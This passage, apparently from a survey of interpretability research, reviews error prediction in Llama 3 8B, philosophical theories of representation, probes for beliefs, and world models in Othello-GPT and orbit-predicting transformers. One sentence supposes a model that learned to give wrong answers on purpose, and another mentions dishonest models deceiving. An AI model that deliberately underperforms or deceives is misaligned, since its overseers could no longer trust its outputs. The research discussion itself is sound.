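Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea by trying to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers would be wrong. They used five tasks: choosing the right name, judging whether a price lies between two others, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. For each task they made two kinds of unfamiliar prompt by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency, the language or the wording. The model made more mistakes on these prompts. For example, rephrasing the name task reduced its accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent.

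Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses a causal variable that researchers have already located on familiar prompts. With prices, it works like this:

1. Use DAS on prompts in dollars to find the state that records whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new prompt in Turkish lira and save that state.
3. Write the saved state into several dollar prompts that the model normally answers correctly.
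4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

A high share suggests that the model handled the lira prompt in its usual way, so its answer is probably right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers. The team compared the method with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its answer) and with a probe trained to detect wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

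| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and on average it scored 13.84 per cent better than earlier methods. It had no such advantage on familiar prompts, where the probe scored 0.96 on prices and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Changing the currency reduced the probe's score to 0.63, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.86. The probe had apparently learned signs of error that were reliable only for prices in dollars.

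A simpler method, value probing, trains a classifier to tell the variable's possible values apart and treats an uncertain classification as a warning. It usually did worse than counterfactual simulation, so knowing where the variable is doesn't guarantee good predictions.

Huang and colleagues also found that error prediction can distinguish between explanations that IIA can't. States with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relation no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. The team suggests that the model computes these states easily whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend that researchers choosing between states with similar IIA prefer the one that predicts errors better. This rule is sensible for choosing a monitor, but an early step that rarely goes wrong can still be part of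 the mechanism.

The method depends on already having a good causal model. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the team knew only how the AI model handles the multiple-choice format, and overall the causal methods predicted correctness there no better than the AI model's confidence did. The team also tested only whether these methods could predict if an answer is right. Predicting which wrong answer the AI model will give would be a stronger test of an explanation.

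### Predicting from a sign

Successful prediction doesn't always require a causal explanation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets nested properly. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but nest incorrectly, and the networks saw no such strings in training.

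The team looked for attention heads that detect where a string has closed more brackets than it has opened. Networks that had such heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But ablating the heads showed that some types suppress the rule instead of carrying it out. In a second experiment, on 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted how the networks would treat new sentences, but ablating it made no difference.

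Across many networks, having these heads goes with having learned the nesting rule, so they are useful for prediction even when the rule doesn't depend on them. An attention pattern that predicts a rule therefore supports only the claim that the two go together in networks trained in this way. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' result supports a causal explanation because their method makes the network use the saved state and checks the effect.

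The bracket networks also show a weakness in explanations based on familiar inputs. Some single-layer networks judged new strings by the first bracket alone, accepting any that began with an opening one. They couldn't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of string. If so, an explanation could be correct for every familiar input and fail on new ones because a different mechanism takes over. Ablation on familiar strings wouldn't reliably detect this problem, since the effects of removing a head on those strings were only weakly related to the effects of removing it on new ones.

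## Deciding what an internal state represents

An explanation that passes every test so far, including tests on new inputs, may establish that a network sets some state according to the second pair of objects and uses that state to choose its answer. People usually then say what the state means. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces, the counterpart to B2 means something like "those two faces have the same expression". On this reading, the state is about the faces, and it would be mistaken if one were smiling and the other frowning.

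Philosophers call an internal state a vehicle and what it represents its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the activations and sometimes a property of the input. Swaps and ablations are good ways to find vehicles, but to find the content, researchers also need some view of what gives a state its content.

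### How a state can be wrong

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, so resemblance can't settle which of them it shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, it is apparently a photo of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. A single coincidence isn't enough to give a state meaning, however. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who developed two of the best-known causal theories, both relied on what *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) calls "law-governed or otherwise reliable relations with the world".

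A reliable relation alone does not allow for error. If smoke means fire in the way that tree rings mean years of growth, there has to be a fire. A network might open a dog flap when its camera shows a dog. One of its states, X, might turn on for dogs but also for a fox at dusk. If X represents whatever turns it on, it means "dog or fox" and is right about the fox. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and each theory must explain why X means "dog".

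On Dretske's account, a teacher makes sure during training that X responds to dogs and not to other things, and X thereby acquires the function of indicating dogs. If a fox turns X on afterwards, X misrepresents it as a dog. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, which matters less for a network whose weights stop changing on a known date. His harder objection is that a fox that came by just before training ended would also have turned X on, so we could equally say that the network had learned "dog or fox". We could reply that the trainer would have marked the fox as an error, but then the content of X depends on what the trainer had in mind, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming that anybody's thoughts already had content.

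Fodor's own theory decides what a state X represents by comparing how its causes depend on each other. Foxes turn X on only because dogs do. If dogs could no longer turn X on, foxes couldn't either, but dogs still could if foxes couldn't. This one-way dependence makes X about dogs, so X is mistaken when a fox turns it on. Adams and Aizawa objected that an electrode could produce the matching state in a brain whether or not dogs could. Overwriting an activation in a network likewise turns X on even if no dog ever has, so Fodor needs a reason to exclude such causes.

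Nicholas Shea's theory starts with behaviour that learning or natural selection has made reliable. A state gets its content from the relation to the world that the system exploits to produce that behaviour. Training made the network reliable at opening the flap for dogs, and X's correlation with dogs helps to explain how it succeeds. So X means "dog", and the fox got in because X misrepresented it as a dog.

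The relation can also be a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a city. Llama's circle of months corresponds to the calendar in this way. But the model doesn't seem to use the circle for addition, so on Shea's view the circle can't get its content from helping the model add.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2019) answers Frances Egan's objection that the theory leaves content with nothing to explain. In the flap example, "X turned on and X opens the flap" already explains how the fox got in. "X means dog" also identifies which of X's correlations made the network good at its job, and therefore which openings count as failures.

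### Probe, remove, shift

Researchers can make progress without choosing between these theories. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property, and turns each into an experiment. The last column of the table applies the criteria to B2.

| Criterion | Experiment | Result for B2 |
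|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries information about the property | Train a probe to read the property from the state | B2 matches the second pair's answer on all sixteen inputs |
| Use: the system uses that information for the task | Remove the information and see whether performance falls | If a coin toss sets B2, the output is right only half the time |
| Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property | Shift a wrong state to the right value and see whether performance improves | If a fault sets B2 to 0 on (1, 1, 0, 0), the output is wrong, and restoring B2 to 1 corrects it |

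The first experiment measures how far the state reduces uncertainty about the property. If Z is the property and h the state, the information is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z given h)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A probe's average error in bits can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once h is known, apart from chance variation in the sample. For example, a property with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, so if the probe's error is 0.2 bits, the state carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

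Removal is harder because nobody knows how the rest of the model reads the state. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the possible ways of reading it. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly as they were. It should also damage the model's output in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer may be worse, but it is still treating the subject as singular.

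To illustrate the third experiment, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could shift the state until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, that supports the view that the state misrepresented the word, which it could do only if it carried information about parts of speech.

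Existing methods only approximate these experiments. In one removal method, researchers train a linear probe, delete the information it uses, and repeat until linear probes fail. Non-linear probes can sometimes still recover the property, and the deletions may damage other information. Harding also sees a gap in the argument from swaps. Copying in a state from another input shows the effect of a correct state only if the network was right about that other input.

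B2 meets all three criteria, as Geiger and colleagues say, provided that B1 is right. If faults set both B1 and B2 to 0 on (1, 1, 0, 0), the two states still agree, and the output is correct by luck. Correcting B2 alone then makes the output wrong. Since correcting a mistaken state can make performance worse, researchers need to know something about the other states before they interpret the result.

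The case of the rewired circuit is more contentious. Nothing in the circuit depends on D1, its record of the first pair, so D1 fails the test of use. Geiger and colleagues still say the circuit represents the first pair's sameness, because the combined operation on D1 and D2 has the right effects. If so, the vehicle of the representation is an operation that someone could perform on the circuit, rather than a pattern in its activations. They acknowledge that loose rules for matching a network to an algorithm may allow too many representations.

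### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) agrees that a representation must carry information and that the system must exploit it, but rejects the third criterion, held by both Harding and Shea, that correct representations should help explain success and incorrect ones should help explain failure. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they always hold it the wrong way round, and someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well if they drive only on highways.

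These examples count against a simple link between accuracy and success, and so against relying too heavily on the third experiment. If a model had learned to give wrong answers on purpose, correcting one of its states might not improve its score. But the examples don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. The second map is useful despite its mistakes, so it is a representation that can be wrong. Yetman's other example is knowledge, which represents the world and can't be false. A defender of the criterion could answer that "knowledge" names states that have turned out right, and that a state of the same kind could have been wrong.

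Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task. Harding's criteria test whether a state represents a property for a particular task, such as judging grammar. But a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Saying that the map represents the city only for that one journey would explain much less. Yetman therefore asks whether the state supports robust behaviour related to the property in general, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.

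Harding restricts each test to a task stated in advance because philosophers disagree about whether language models' states refer to the world at all without human interpretation, and the restriction lets researchers test a state without resolving that dispute. Yetman accepts that this is not a serious fault in an experimental method. The two positions are compatible if each experiment supports a claim only about its own task, and researchers who want to make a broader claim test several tasks that involve the same property.

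### What a belief would require

Some researchers claim to have found what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take this to mean that the model internally marks statements as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
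- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and don't change when someone rewords a statement.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state as it would on a belief.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that the internal state it reads represents truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements are usually also easy to verify online or widely believed, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect truth well. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

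Researchers can test whether a model's internal state is coherent as a representation of truth without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't treat "even" and "odd" as both likely. However, a state that tracks what most Westerners believe may also be roughly coherent, so it could pass the test while representing opinion instead of truth.

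Uniformity mainly benefits researchers. If a direction found with statements about cities also works for statements about plants, they may be able to use it to learn what a model believes on subjects where nobody has checked. The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging, since one study found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. A model's failure to meet this standard is therefore stronger evidence against a general lie detector than against the model having beliefs.

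Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. But a belief's effects depend on what else is going on in the model. True beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a dishonest one to deceive them, so researchers can't always predict what changing a belief should do.

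Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's third criterion, that a representation can be wrong, as redundant for beliefs, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. The dispute over this criterion therefore seems to have little practical effect for beliefs, since both sides would run the same intervention and disagree only about whether the definition should list the possibility of error separately.

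### Same role, different content

Many philosophers think that a state's content depends at least partly on its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Functional-role theorists hold that this role fully determines the content. Geiger and colleagues quote Daniel Dennett's remark that content "must be a function of its function in the system". The dependence on causal role explains how a network can inherit content from an algorithm. In the hand-built equality network, h₃ and h₄ jointly play the same causal role as B2, so together they represent whether the second pair matches. This dependence also makes claims about content testable, because interventions can show whether a state has the claimed role.

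Others think that two systems could play the same role but differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a column of mercury in a glass tube, whose height depends on both temperature and air pressure. The same tube, with the same causal dependencies, can serve as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Similarly, if one copy of the equality circuit receives faces and another receives arrows, B2 is about expressions in the first and directions in the second, though every rule inside them is the same. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content.

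The functional-role theorist can reply that a state's role includes its connections to the world. Faces affect one copy and arrows affect the other, so the two copies' full roles differ. The tube is a harder case for the theorist, because temperature and pressure affect it in the same way whatever people call it. The theorist would have to count what people do with the reading as part of its role, and then nobody could discover the content by studying the tube.

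A state's history may also affect what it represents. Shea accepts that an exact duplicate of a person, created by accident, would at first have none of the functions on which his theory bases content. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator produced a trained network's weights by chance, the copy would respond identically to every intervention, but its states would represent nothing yet. A functional-role theorist can fairly say that this difference doesn't help predict what the network will do, but it does affect what counts as a mistake. For example, if air pressure pushes up the mercury in an instrument, the reading is false if the instrument was made to measure temperature but true if it was made to measure pressure.

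### Contents that always occur together

An intervention study can show that a network uses a state, but even a perfect set of swaps may not settle what the state represents. Suppose someone reverses two of the equality circuit's rules, so that B1 and B2 are 1 when a pair differs and 0 when it matches. C still compares them, so the new circuit gives the same output as the original on every input and after every swap. But a 1 in B2 now means "different", which a researcher can learn only by looking at which inputs turn B2 on.

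Looking at the inputs isn't always enough either. If every matching pair of faces in an experiment consists of two copies of one drawing, B2 could be about expressions or about drawings. Swapping B2 gives the same result under both labels, because the experimenter copies the same value whichever label is used. Two different smiling faces would separate the hypotheses. When two properties usually occur together, Harding recommends intervening on inputs that have only one of them.

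If raising the refusal score makes a chatbot refuse, the state might represent the request as harmful, or it might be closer to an instruction to refuse. Williams and colleagues note that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, and that researchers have barely studied whether models contain such a distinction. Researchers could test this by raising the score and asking the chatbot whether the request is harmful, without asking it to carry the request out. A change in its judgement would suggest that the state represents harmfulness, but researchers would need to rule out a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

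Sometimes no available input separates two contents. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't tell them apart and called both "jade". Anything that stopped one from producing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so Fodor's one-way dependence can't select either. In the equality circuit, "A3 and A4 are equal" and "A3 and A4 contain an even number of 1s" are true of exactly the same inputs. If the circuit also accepted the value 2, the pair 0 and 2 could separate them, since its values are unequal but it contains zero 1s, which is an even number. With only 0 and 1, the results of every probe, removal and shift fit both descriptions. Harding allows that when researchers can't control for one property while changing another, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

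## Testing whether the model has learned the laws of its subject

A network may represent where a robot vacuum cleaner is but be unable to work out that rolling forward would take it into the sofa. The network has learned a dependency between things in its domain if its own states depend on each other in the same way, so that it could answer "what if" questions about the room.

Accurate prediction isn't enough to show that a model has learned the laws of its subject. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. But we can't work out from the shape of an orbit how the planet would move if the sun were twice as heavy. We can work that out from Newton's law of gravitation, which also explains Kepler's ellipses.

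Finding a state that the network uses doesn't settle the question either. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying networks that learn several board games, defines a game by a starting board and two rules. The validation rule, V, gives the legal moves on any board, and the update rule, U, gives the board after a move. If researchers edit a network's record of the board and its moves change to match, they have evidence about V. But because they supplied the new board themselves, they have learned little about how the network normally gets from one board to the next.

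### Empty beakers

In an early test using text, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) further trained two language models, BART and T5, on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Each text began with the contents of every beaker, and the model had to predict the next instruction.

A linear probe then predicted each beaker's current contents from the activations for the words that had first described it. With T5, the probe got the full contents of 75.5 per cent of beakers right, compared with 62.7 per cent when assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9 per cent when probing a network with random weights. It got every beaker right in only 14.3 per cent of texts.

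For the intervention, the team wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. The team then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the model's run on the first text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but after the swap the model should avoid instructions that need liquid from either. With the swap, 75.4 per cent of T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts. BART's figure rose to 57.7 per cent, from 20.4 and 16.1.

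So the models had learned something, though not reliably, about what draining a beaker does and what can't be done with an empty one. The team left open whether the models' impossible instructions came from mistaken internal states or from a failure to use correct ones.

### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello offers a stricter test because its rules are exact. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" doesn't show these flips, so a reader has to work out the colours.

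In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million games of random legal play. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a copy trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

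At the best layer, a probe with a hidden layer misread only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights. Linear probes misread at least 20 per cent at every layer, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. In the notation of the equality circuit, black = same(mine, black to move), and a linear probe can't compute that comparison.

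The probes could still have misled the researchers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe that had learned the rules of Othello in its own training might work out the board on its own from the list of moves.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network continue. If the new board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's eight most likely moves and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Over another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

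This is strong evidence that the network applies something like V to whatever board its activations hold, because a memorised list of games would not help it with an impossible board. Such edits may well take the activations outside their natural range, but a hidden pathway would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves for so many different boards.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show how a network computes which discs to flip.

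### Many local rules

A person following a game would apply U after each move, up to sixty times. An eight-layer network can't do this, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. By the time the network has computed the board after one move, the layers that would use it to compute the next board have already run.

Researchers who traced Othello-GPT's computation in 2024 found many local rules. One neuron was active when a player had just moved to A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushed the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". The rule applied only to that part of the board, and it was sometimes wrong, but later layers then corrected the result. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also had a single general algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the process as two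 steps, updating the board and then choosing legal moves, but each step could consist of many local rules.

Whether a model with a patchwork of local rules counts as having learned the law depends on where the rules fail. If they give the right board after every legal sequence of moves, they support the same counterfactuals about legal play as U. But unlike a general rule, a patchwork can have gaps in positions that the training games rarely covered.

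How much of the board depends on flips also matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a floor for the Othello probes using a summary of who played on each square and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped, so only accuracy above the floor is evidence that the network computes the flips. By this measure, the case for a world model is strongest when the probes look for "mine" and "yours".

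*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It rose as games went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. So the network follows the rules less closely than its preferred moves suggest, though still quite well. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. The team also measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. A detector based on this distance ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent with a sparse autoencoder. These results are correlational, and the paper leaves causal tests to future work.

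Keyon Vafa and others found in 2024 that a version of the network trained on real championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. This version therefore usually failed at the "what if" question of how a game would continue after a different move. Random play may teach the rules better because it covers many positions that experts avoid, much as randomly coloured digits helped the image networks learn shape. But the set of random games was also more than a hundred times larger, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

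### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the laws that explain them, as Newton did (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

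They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The team repeated the exercise with about 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

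The network had enough examples to find Newton's law if it had already organised its inputs into masses, positions and velocities. A simple method that used the true values of these quantities recovered the law from all five samples, so the network's failure wasn't due to a lack of data.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations. It examines which inputs a network treats alike when it learns something new. For Othello, it works like this:

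1. Collect move lists, many of which lead to the same board by different routes.
2. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled lists.
3. Record its predictions for lists it hasn't seen.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Because the labels are random, the network can't know the label of a board it hasn't seen. But if it has organised the game by boards, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The probe measures both:

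- R = P(same prediction, given the same board)
- D = 1 − P(same prediction, given different boards)

The team rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gave the same answer would score 1 on R but 0 on D.

The Othello transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. A transformer that began the test with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had made the network worse at telling different boards apart. It was especially likely to merge boards that have the same legal moves: its D was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. This makes sense because its training rewarded it only for predicting moves.

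The network may still have a usable record of the board despite this result. In a separate test, the team trained it to predict which colour had more discs. Training on Othello beforehand raised its accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent, even though counting discs has little to do with legal moves. The edits to Othello-GPT also suggest a usable record of the board. The low scores are better evidence about how the network generalises from a few examples than about what its activations contain.

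The orbit result has a similar limit. Further training changes the weights, so the test shows what the network easily learns next, not how it predicted positions before. The network may already have been computing something like a force, in a form that further training didn't use.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's full orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the predictions for the remaining values were poor. The training text of such models includes Newton's law, so the most likely explanation is that they failed to identify where to apply it.

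### Getting from Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the lists of numbers representing neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear direction matched the true coordinate with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network can't calculate the distance r accurately, let alone a force that depends on r².

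Liu and colleagues made three changes. They fed in coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would build up less, and limited how many past positions the network could use. With the first two changes and a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With a short history, it developed representations of force.

Newton's law helps to explain why history matters. If r₁ and r₂ are a planet's last two positions relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short time step, the next position is approximately:

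r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ − GM(Δt)² r₂ / |r₂|³

The force calculation needs only two past positions, whereas fitting an ellipse without knowing the law takes more. The two methods would also make different predictions if a collision knocked a planet off course. The force calculation would be right again after two new positions, but a fitted ellipse would still depend partly on the old orbit.

So the earlier failure shows that a transformer can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn one. The new result also covers less than Newton's law. GM is always 1 in the simulated orbits that Liu and colleagues describe, so the network can't learn how the force depends on mass.

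### Agents that cope with change

Two theorems from Google DeepMind use an agent's performance to derive what it must have learned. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its policy is the rule that determines its choice in each situation.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, with a pay-off that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. They assume that:

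- the decision doesn't affect the relevant part of the world, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather
- the best decision can change when the world changes
- someone may intervene on any variable, including ones the agent can't see, or choose at random between such interventions
- the agent knows which interventions are possible and how likely each one is, and still makes the best decision without further training

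For almost all worlds of this kind, the agent's decisions then determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the pay-off. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, with equal stakes either way, and can't see the weather. Let p be the chance of a storm if someone lowers the air pressure. The agent is told that someone will lower the pressure with probability q and will otherwise prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then qp, so the agent should bet on a storm only if qp is above 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. An agent that had learned only the correlation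 between barometers and storms would bet on a storm whenever someone lowered a barometer's mercury by hand, and it would often lose.

These assumptions are very demanding. Some interventions, such as preventing a storm, are impossible to carry out, and no real system performs well after every possible intervention. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well after fewer interventions to have learned only part of the causal model.

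### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the world the same and vary the goals. The agent sees the whole state of a finite world in which it can get from any state to any other. P is the fixed probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An algorithm that only observes its choices can then produce an estimate, P̂, with a limited error:

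|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps.

The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, a robot about to push a sticky door 100 times might choose between aiming for at most k openings and more than k. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. If it switches goals when k is about 70, the door must open on about 70 per cent of pushes.

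The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it achieves with its next action even though P can't be inferred from its policy. They also tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

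A "world model" in this theorem is a set of probabilities for what happens next after each action, which is less than a law like Newton's. In a world where the agent can't affect the planets, Kepler's ellipses would provide all the probabilities the agent would need. Richens and colleagues also point out that such probabilities don't settle which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent could pursue its goals perfectly without having learned whether air pressure moves the mercury in a barometer or the reverse. An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with changes to the world itself than to pursue new goals in the same world.

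### Finding the model inside the agent

Both theorems recover a model from the agent's policy, so they apply whatever the agent is made of. They don't show where the model is or how the agent uses it. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, and Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Likewise, the outputs of the equality circuit and its rewired version carry the same information, although B1 affects the output in only one of them.

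To find a model inside the agent, researchers have to change its states, as they did with Othello-GPT. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because requiring an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its picture of the world nearly amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes sensible responses. The Othello researchers tested for them by counting the network's mistakes on 2,000 edited boards, and it could have failed on any of them.
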